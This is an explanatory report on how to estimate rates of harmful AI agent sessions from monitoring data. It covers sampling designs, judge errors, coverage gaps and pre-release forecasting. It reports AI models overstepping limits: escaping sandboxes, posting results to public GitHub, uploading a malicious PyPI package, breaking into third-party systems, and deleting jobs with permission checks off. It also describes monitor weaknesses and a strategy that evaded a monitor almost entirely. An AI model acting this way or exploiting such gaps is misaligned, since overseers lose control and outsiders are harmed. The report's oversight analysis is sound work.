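The stratified sample also gives an estimate of the monitor's recall. If the monitor flags every high-score session, it catches an estimated 2,000 of 2,495 harmful sessions, or 80%. But given the interval for the low-score group, recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports this problem with a scanner for agent transcripts. The plan was to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, but it was still hard to reach the target of 100 confirmed violations, and the recall estimates had wide intervals.

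### Weighting by the chance of selection

The stratified calculation is a special case of a method that counts each reviewed session as 1/p sessions, where p is its probability of selection. Reviewers read one in 20 of the high-score sessions, so each counts as 20. They read one in 495 of the low-score sessions, so each counts as 495. The total is again 100 × 20 + 1 × 495 = 2,495.

With weights, the operator can give each session its own probability of being sampled instead of sorting sessions into groups. That probability can rise smoothly with the monitor's score, the number of actions or the money at stake. The operator has to record the probabilities when it draws the sample, and each must be above zero, because sessions that reviewers can never see can't contribute to the estimate.

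Pinterest runs a system like this every day. It sets the chance of selecting a post in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking posts can be selected. Dobi and colleagues report that in three policy areas this yielded 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per review as sampling by views alone.

Finding more violations in a sample doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with score weighting. That sample included very few low-score posts, so each one had a very large weight in the estimate. An operator that judged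 sampling designs by how many violations reviewers found would have picked the one with the widest interval.

The weights also protect the estimate when the risk model becomes outdated. In the same simulation, severely degrading the scores widened the interval by 63% but shifted the estimate by less than 0.3% of its value. An operator can therefore retrain its monitor without causing a false jump in the estimated harm rate, as long as people or a separate, stable judge supply the labels.

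### Combining human and machine labels

Stratification uses the monitor's scores before the review. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its labels afterwards. People label a random sample, the monitor labels everything, and the operator adjusts the human result according to whether the sample looks unusually suspicious:

estimate = harmful share in the human-labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all sessions − flagged share of the sample)

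The number λ (lambda) sets how much the monitor's flags adjust the estimate. Suppose people label 10,000 random sessions and find 27 harmful, or 0.27%. The monitor flags 1.3% of the sample but only 1.2% of the whole fleet, so the sample probably has a slightly higher rate of harm than the fleet, and the estimate should come down. Setting λ = 1 subtracts the full 0.1-point difference and gives 0.17%. This is too large a correction, because most of the extra flags are probably false alarms. For a monitor with 80% recall and 99% specificity, the λ that minimises the variance is about 0.17, which gives an estimate of 0.25%.

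In this case, adding a million machine labels reduces the variance by only about 13%, as much as adding about 1,500 human labels would. Using λ = 1 would roughly quadruple the variance compared with ignoring the monitor. If the monitor had only one false alarm per 10,000 harmless sessions, the machine labels would cut the variance by about 75%, making the 10,000 human labels as informative as about 40,000 alone.

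*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the best λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by a number close to zero when the judge is poor, which magnifies errors. Fiedler also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a tuned version of prediction-powered inference more precise than Rogan–Gladen. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to use the method to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. This test is more useful than an exact rate to an operator that has promised to keep harm below 0.1%.

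Prediction-powered inference requires a human-labelled sample that represents the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if harm is more common in the labelled set than in the sessions under study. Staged attacks can therefore be used to measure recall, but not as the labelled sample for this method.

### How social platforms measure forbidden content

Social media companies have for years estimated how often rare violations occur in huge collections of logs. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of video views that go to videos that break its rules. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that YouTube counts views because a violating video that thousands of people watch within hours does more damage than one that stays up for a day and gets 100 views.

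According to Barnett, a statistician at MIT, YouTube samples thousands of views each day from five strata, four based on a classifier's score and one for videos without a score. Trained reviewers label the videos, and YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. From early 2020 to early 2021, the quarterly rate stayed between 0.17% and 0.20%, with margins of 0.010 to 0.015 percentage points. Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's assessment, and Barnett did not see the underlying data. The margins are plausible, though, because averaging Barnett's hypothetical daily sample of 4,000 views over 91 days gives a margin of about 0.011 points.

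These margins cover only sampling error. YouTube states that its confidence intervals don't take the quality of its reviewers into account. Figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how much reviewers can affect the measured rate. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a similar measure, the percentage of content views that were of violating content, with a 95% range. In late 2025, the range for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The measured rate rose by about half, an increase of more than the width of either range, and the company does not attribute any of it to a change in what people saw. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation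 for several increases in the preceding quarter.

A fall in the measured rate can be just as ambiguous. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 because language models closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. Without a set of posts that both the old and new labellers judged, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the new measuring method. An operator that changes its judge should run the old and new judges on the same sessions for a while and publish both rates.

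Pinterest has gone furthest in replacing human labels with a language model's. The model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of three example policy areas, enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. People label a random subsample, chosen with the same probabilities, so that Pinterest can track the model's errors. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. When the rate jumps, the system relabels the same items, and experts check the violations that most influence the estimate before anyone treats the jump as real. The experts' labels form a "golden set", the reference for judging both human and AI labellers (*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026).

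### What changes with long transcripts

Agent operators can copy the sampling methods almost unchanged, but labelling takes much more work. At five minutes per session, a daily sample of 4,000 would need about 42 full-time reviewers. Half an hour is more realistic for a session that ran all day, and at that rate the sample would need 250. Machine labels also cost more. Pinterest's model processes about 3,000 tokens of policy and 400 tokens per image, while a single long agent transcript could run to 100,000 tokens or more.

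False alarms also accumulate over a session. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 5% of harmless 50-action sessions, assuming independent errors. Specificity measured on short excerpts therefore can't be used to correct a per-session rate. The operator has to measure specificity on whole sessions of realistic length, and probably separately for short and long ones.

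Reviewers could save time by reading only parts of each transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This is a good way to learn what a set of logs contains, but it risks biasing a rate estimate, since an agent that deletes a database halfway through and finishes politely would count as harmless. Reading a random tenth of each transcript and counting each harmful action ten times would fix the bias in principle. But one low-score case in the example above would then stand for 4,950 sessions instead of 495, and reviewers would often lack the context to recognise harm.

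Privacy restricts sampling more for agent sessions than for public posts. Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct but still cover surfaces with more than 90% of all views. An agent session is much closer to a private conversation than to a public post, so an operator that excluded private material would have almost nothing left to sample. Customers whose contracts forbid storage are also missing from the estimate, however well the operator samples the rest.

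### When AI judges make different errors on different models

An operator often cares less about the level of harm than about whether a new model is worse than the old one. If the operator measures the judge's recall and specificity once and uses them for both models, a change in the judge's error rates can look like a change in harm. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.25% for both models, but the new model's style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old figures would give about 0.50% for the new model, so the operator would wrongly conclude that harm had doubled.

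Fiedler found an extreme case of this on real data when comparing the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points better, but it appeared 12.7 points worse in the raw verdicts of an AI judge, Mistral Large. After correcting both models with the same error rates, it appeared 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

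Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one, was only 0.09 for the judge on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, where random guessing would score zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before trusting any corrected comparison, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between the models. This check isn't sufficient for rare harms. The monitor with 80% recall and 98.8% specificity has a fairly high J of 0.79, but an error of 0.2 percentage points in its specificity is still as large as the signal.

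Published calibration sets tend to be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% recall) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8% specificity). The paper applied the Rogan–Gladen correction and, as is good practice, included the uncertainty in both figures in its intervals. However, three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be tolerable when measuring something common, but it is far too wide for a harm that occurs in one session in 1,000.

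Judges also differ a lot from one another. In one Pinterest policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above that of a single trained human reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. Gemini's false-alarm rate was 3.3 points above the reviewer's, and Claude's was 2.7 points below. Switching from one model to the other could therefore shift the measured rate by several points. A majority vote of three AI judges did better than most single models, but voting won't remove an error that all three share.

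Shared errors are a particular danger with new kinds of misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which agents could recover the correct code from the project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a problematic action involving that history as not suspicious. The paper's own tool groups and displays unusual actions for a person to inspect. Uniform sampling took 6 to 23 times as much reviewing to reach confirmed problems. To estimate a rate, an operator would still need a random sample of the sessions that its monitor classifies as harmless.

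### When people disagree about the labels

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, although reviewers often disagree. Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Two reviewers who each marked a random 0.25% of sessions as harmful would agree on 99.5% of all sessions. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether reports of AI incidents matched a given kind of harm. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for harms involving chatbots.

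An AI judge agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.81. The comparison involved only three or four people per topic, and the researchers call it a sanity check. High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is right, since it may share their mistakes.

When abuse is rare, human reviewers' errors can badly distort the estimated rate, just as a monitor's can. In one Pinterest policy area, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items. Those test items were probably harder than average. But in the stratified example, even a 0.1% error rate would produce two false cases on average among the 2,000 low-score reviews. Each would count as 495 sessions, and together they would add about 0.1 percentage points to a rate of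 0.25%.

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person reread every session that the first marked as harmful, because there are so few. Meta may use two reviewers for a sample, with a third to break ties, and Pinterest validates its model against the majority vote of three people. Rereading only the positives removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed cases, so the operator should also send a random set of sessions marked harmless to a second reviewer. Some disagreements will remain because the rule is unclear, for example when the transcript doesn't show whether a security test was authorised. The operator can then publish two rates, one counting only the sessions that every reviewer called harmful and one counting those that at least one reviewer did.

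## What it means when monitoring finds nothing

Companies often report that their monitors have found no cases of the most serious harm. Such a result puts an upper limit on the rate of serious harm but doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit is easy to calculate, but it holds only if the sessions are independent of one another and the monitor reads all of them, catches a known share of the harmful ones, and is no worse at catching serious harm than minor harm. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each of these assumptions.

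### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of sessions is harmful. The chance that one session is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent sessions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the highest p at which finding nothing would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

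p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is one-sided; the two-sided intervals used earlier would give an upper limit of 3.7 ÷ n. If the operator had found one case instead of none, the one-sided limit would be 4.7 ÷ n, so the statistical difference between the two results is much smaller than it looks in a press release.

With a monitor of recall s, each session has a chance of p × s of producing a detection. Replacing p with p × s in the derivation gives:

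p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

The table applies this to 10 million sessions with no detections. The last column assumes a fleet that runs 100 million sessions a week, as in the earlier example.

| Recall | Highest rate compatible with finding nothing | Harmful sessions per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 60 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 300 |

If the monitor has perfect recall, the 10 million sessions contain no harm, and the limit matters only for predicting what similar sessions will contain. The sessions may still contain undetected harm if recall is only 50%. If four of them were harmful, the monitor would miss all four about 6% of the time.

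A monitor with mediocre recall can still detect an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. Anthropic argued in its April 2026 risk update that a model inclined to sabotage would probably try more than once. A monitor with 50% recall would catch at least one of five attempts 97% of the time if its misses are independent. But if an agent does the same thing each time and the monitor can't recognise it, the monitor will miss all five.

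### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI published one of the largest results of this kind in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Its monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the company's own coding agents read and did, including their written reasoning. Across tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the rate of top-severity sessions was below 1 in 6.7 million if the monitor caught every such session, or 1 in 3.3 million if it caught half of them.

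The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, which is very high. But the remaining 0.1% came mostly from custom or local setups, so it wasn't a random selection. Suppose it amounted to 20,000 sessions and one in 1,000 of them was seriously harmful. It would then contain 20 such sessions, while the covered traffic would contain only about three even at its upper limit with perfect recall. There is no evidence that this happened, but the 99.9% figure can't rule it out. In general:

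overall rate = coverage × rate in covered sessions + (1 − coverage) × rate in uncovered sessions

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the abuse rate only for sessions that monitoring covers. An operator has to bound the rate in the other sessions some other way, such as by reading a random sample of them or blocking the setups that can't be monitored.

The 1,000 moderate alerts show that the monitor was working. If it misgraded a serious session as moderate, that session would be among them, and the top-level count would still be zero. One person could read all 1,000 in about two weeks at five minutes each, which is little work for checking the zero count.

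A limit based on past sessions also applies only to the mix of models and tasks in those sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. In one case it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it got around its sandbox's restrictions (a sandbox is an isolated computing environment) and posted them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model. Tens of millions of sessions with less persistent models would have been weak evidence about this one.

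OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its new safeguards in the several weeks after it added them and restored limited access. It didn't give the number of sessions, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention.

### Eleven months without a flag

Anthropic had a much larger coverage gap on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

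A flag count of zero can mean that nobody misused the models or that the monitor was switched off. An operator can tell the difference by checking for the usual false alarms. When Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the period, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 109 a month. A working monitor of similar sensitivity would almost never have gone a week without a flag. If a busy platform produces no flags at all, operators should treat that as a fault until someone has checked.

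The strength of the later review's null result depends on which transcripts people read. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

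If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, then by the rule of three up to 10% of that group could be real misuse. An exact calculation that accounts for the group's small size puts the limit at 34 transcripts. This matters because, as Anthropic conceded, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026. One person could have read the other 348 transcripts in less than a week.

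Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also said the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. Its February 2026 risk report did not consider the human-feedback platforms, and the company has since raised that report's rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". A coverage figure can have the same flaw, because its denominator leaves out any traffic that people overlooked.

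### Sampling and unlogged sessions

Even where monitoring is in place, it may cover only a small sample of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, gives Anthropic's sampling rates for internal traffic. One monitor covered 25% of consequential tool calls from the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

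A 0.2% sample of exchanges covers more than 0.2% of sessions, because a session has many exchanges and each sampled one includes the conversation so far. A session of 50 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of being sampled at least once. Suppose an operator ran 10 million such sessions, and its monitor had 90% recall on the sampled ones. If the monitor found nothing, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 1 in 290,000 sessions, compared with 1 in 3 million if it had read everything. The true bound would be weaker still, because the sampled exchange may come before the harm.

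Anthropic has argued that gaps in its monitoring coverage probably act like a fixed reduction in recall, because it thinks its models are unlikely to exploit them reliably. If so, an operator can multiply recall by coverage and use the result in the formula. This works when the gaps are unrelated to harm, but one incident suggests they may sometimes be related.

According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out when they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The same session combined no monitoring, weak controls and access to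 sensitive systems. If that combination is common, multiplying recall by coverage will make the limit look stronger than it is.

### Anthropic's two searches for internet access

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its logs for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have gained internet access, and disclosed three incidents. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

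The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts to scan, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Better recall on the 141,000 transcripts scanned would not have found the incident, because the failure was one of coverage.

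Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. These were mostly records of testing and training: all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks used in training), and logs of agents started by other agents. The result is therefore a poor guide to ordinary customer use.

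An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these, which would have taken one person about 370 years at five minutes each. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four before this wider scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presented the scan as the way the company found them.

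Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on recall. A scan with 47% recall would find all four only 5% of the time, so this scan's recall was probably higher, at least for incidents like these. However, Anthropic designed the scan after studying the incidents, which weakens the check. A different kind of serious incident might have left none of the signs that the first stage searched for.

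The size of the second scan is also weak evidence of how safe the models are. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. That is seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The first scan found six harmful runs in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from settings where a model had little chance of reaching the internet.

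Neither rate describes independent events. All seven runs used tests built by one outside partner, and all depended on an open connection that should have been closed. If a flaw in the test environment determines whether harm is possible, a thousand clean runs in one sound environment are little evidence about another. Suppose 10 million clean sessions came from 10,000 environments, each either always safe or always harmful. The rule of three would then use n = 10,000, giving a limit of 0.03% of environments instead of 1 in 3.3 million sessions. Agents that copy one another's behaviour would also violate independence.

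The incidents also took a long time to come to light. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident took about seven months to find. In June, the known number of such incidents was zero, although at least two had already happened.

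Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

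Even with wider coverage, monitoring can miss the most serious harm. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it tested would have missed the most serious of the incidents. One case isn't enough to conclude that monitors are generally worse at catching serious harm, but it shows how average recall can mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful sessions are minor, and a monitor catches 95% of those but only one of the five serious ones, for an overall recall of 91%. An operator that used this figure after finding nothing in 10 million sessions would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about 1 in 3 million. Using the 20% recall for serious cases raises that limit to about 1 in 670,000.

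### How companies measure recall

A random sample of live traffic gives only a rough estimate of recall when harm is rare. Companies therefore also write or generate test transcripts that contain harmful actions, run them through the monitor and count how many it flags.

Anthropic's April update gives unusually detailed results for one of its monitors, which reads both prompts and outputs. The table adds the limit each result would imply if the monitor found nothing in 10 million sessions. SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which an agent attempts a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one.

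| Test cases | Share flagged | Upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| SHADE-Arena attempts with written reasoning | 97% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| The best attack strategy a human tester devised | About 0% | None |

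The monitor's recall therefore depends on the agent's strategy. The first three results change the limit only slightly, but if an agent used the last strategy, finding nothing would be no evidence at all. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models would discover and reliably use such strategies unaided. That judgment may be right, but no number of clean monitoring results can confirm it.

Synthetic cases may also differ from real ones. When Anthropic switched to a version of this monitor that reasons in writing before giving a verdict, recall on the synthetic transcripts rose from 92% to 100%, but the number caught among the seven internal transcripts fell from six to five. A difference of one transcript is far too small to show that the monitor got worse. The internal sample is also too small to show that the monitor is good, since catching five of seven is compatible with a true recall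 anywhere from 29% to 96%.

If a monitor flags all m planted cases, the share of such cases it misses could still be as high as 3 ÷ m, by the rule of three. An operator therefore needs about 60 planted cases with no misses to establish that recall is at least 95% on cases of that type.

A transcript flagged by the first monitor may also never reach a researcher. Anthropic tested its second stage, which discards 95% of the first stage's flags, by planting five transcripts in a day's traffic. Four of the five reached researchers, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%. In live use, the first stage flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on other, more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Both incidents would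 count as successes if recall were measured at the first stage, though no researcher learned of them through the pipeline.

Replayed incidents are less artificial than planted cases. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. This is some evidence that the safeguards' misses were not concentrated among the worst cases.

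But the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. Safeguards designed in response to an incident will also tend to do well on that incident. More fundamentally, a company can replay only the incidents it has discovered, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest. (Anthropic also recreated its incidents in simulation, mainly to see how newer models would behave.)

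A third method is to compare the monitor's flags with what employees report on their own. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and some they had not. If employees came across harmful sessions at random, the share of their reports that the monitor also flagged would be a fair estimate of its recall.

People and monitors probably catch many of the same harmful sessions. Suppose a fleet has 100 harmful sessions, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are subtle. Employees report only the 20 obvious ones. The monitor catches those 20 and 20 of the subtle ones. Its recall appears to be 100% when measured against the employee reports, but it is actually 40%.

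### What outsiders would need to know

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from what companies publish. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring (review after the agent has acted). It criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. It also argues that OpenAI's comparison with employee reports means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI recommends that companies:

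1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the ones a real misaligned model might carry out.

An outsider could use the first three figures to calculate recall for the whole process. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its traffic, its monitoring sends 70% of synthetic attacks to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90% of those. Its effective recall would be 57%, and finding nothing in 10 million sessions would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1.9 million on the harm rate. This bound assumes that unmonitored traffic is no more harmful than monitored traffic, so GovAI is right to ask for coverage by type of deployment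 instead of one overall percentage.

Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts partly meets the second recommendation, but five is very few. The company also said it had not run a similar test on the second stage of its other monitor, and it regularly changed its filters without measuring the effect on recall. The third recommendation matters because reviewers do dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

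OpenAI has said that it sends more severe cases to human review within 30 minutes, but that time starts only once the monitor has flagged a case. The January incident at Anthropic went undetected for seven months because nothing had flagged it, so an average delay calculated from flagged cases would leave it out. Companies that report a clean month should expect to revise some of those reports later, and it would help if they published the revisions.

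A reasonable objection to publishing all this is that future models might learn about weaknesses in monitoring from search results or training data. Anthropic left some weaknesses out of the public version of its April update for this reason, and a detailed map of unmonitored traffic could do the same harm. The objection is much weaker for detection times or the share of planted cases that reach a reviewer, which reveal little about where the gaps are. A company can give an outside tester confidential access to the rest. Anthropic did this with a METR staff member, who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those the company already knew about.

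## Predicting harm rates before a model is released

A developer about to release a model has no logs of its use to sample. It can put the model in a difficult situation many times and count how often it does harm, which gives a conditional rate: the harm rate in that situation. The overall rate, across everything people will use the model for, also depends on how often each situation comes up:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of sessions with that situation × harm rate in it)

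Most pre-release tests measure the harm rate in a few situations and give no information about how often those situations arise.

### Anthropic's re-run of an incident

After its models broke into outside systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anthropic simulated the scenario with a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, the rate of severe harm was 82% for Claude Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

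These percentages alone don't predict harm in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment. Anthropic says it doesn't know that frequency. Suppose a fleet runs 100 million sessions a week on Mythos 5. If one session in a million contains an impossible task of this kind, the 82% rate would mean 82 severely harmful sessions a week. If one in 1,000 does, it would mean 82,000.

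The 82% may not be right even for this situation. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out misbehaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the simulated situation as fake in some way. A model might behave better if it recognised that the systems were real.

The test is more useful for comparing models, but even the comparison depends on the situation. Anthropic ran a separate set of tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox:

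| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.8 in the hacking exercise but much worse in the sandbox tasks. Which model would do more harm overall depends on how often users' tasks resemble each test.

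An operator can use logs from an earlier model to estimate how often agents are given tasks that are impossible within their permissions. Such tasks are probably far more common than severe harm, so a random sample of manageable size could be enough. Multiplying their share of all tasks by the rate of harm when they occur gives a rough forecast for this one source of harm.

### How Deployment Simulation works

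OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes its test situations from real use, so common situations appear often and rare ones rarely. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
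2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind, and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders read the new model's real replies, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

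Freezing the graders keeps a change in their instructions from looking like a change in the model. But the final check only tests whether the team can predict its graders' results. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The team forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

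The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's most prominent result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test built from conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, was correct in seven (54%).

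The 13 cases come from three successive model changes, and only four concern GPT-5.4. The simulation was right and the older test wrong in five cases. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the older test had found no unsafe replies from any model and so couldn't predict a direction. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation had a much smaller advantage, with 20 correct predictions to the older test's 16.

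Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The team compared the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the improvement across all 20 was not significant (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had given a better result for the simulation (p = 0.20), but the team later found it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

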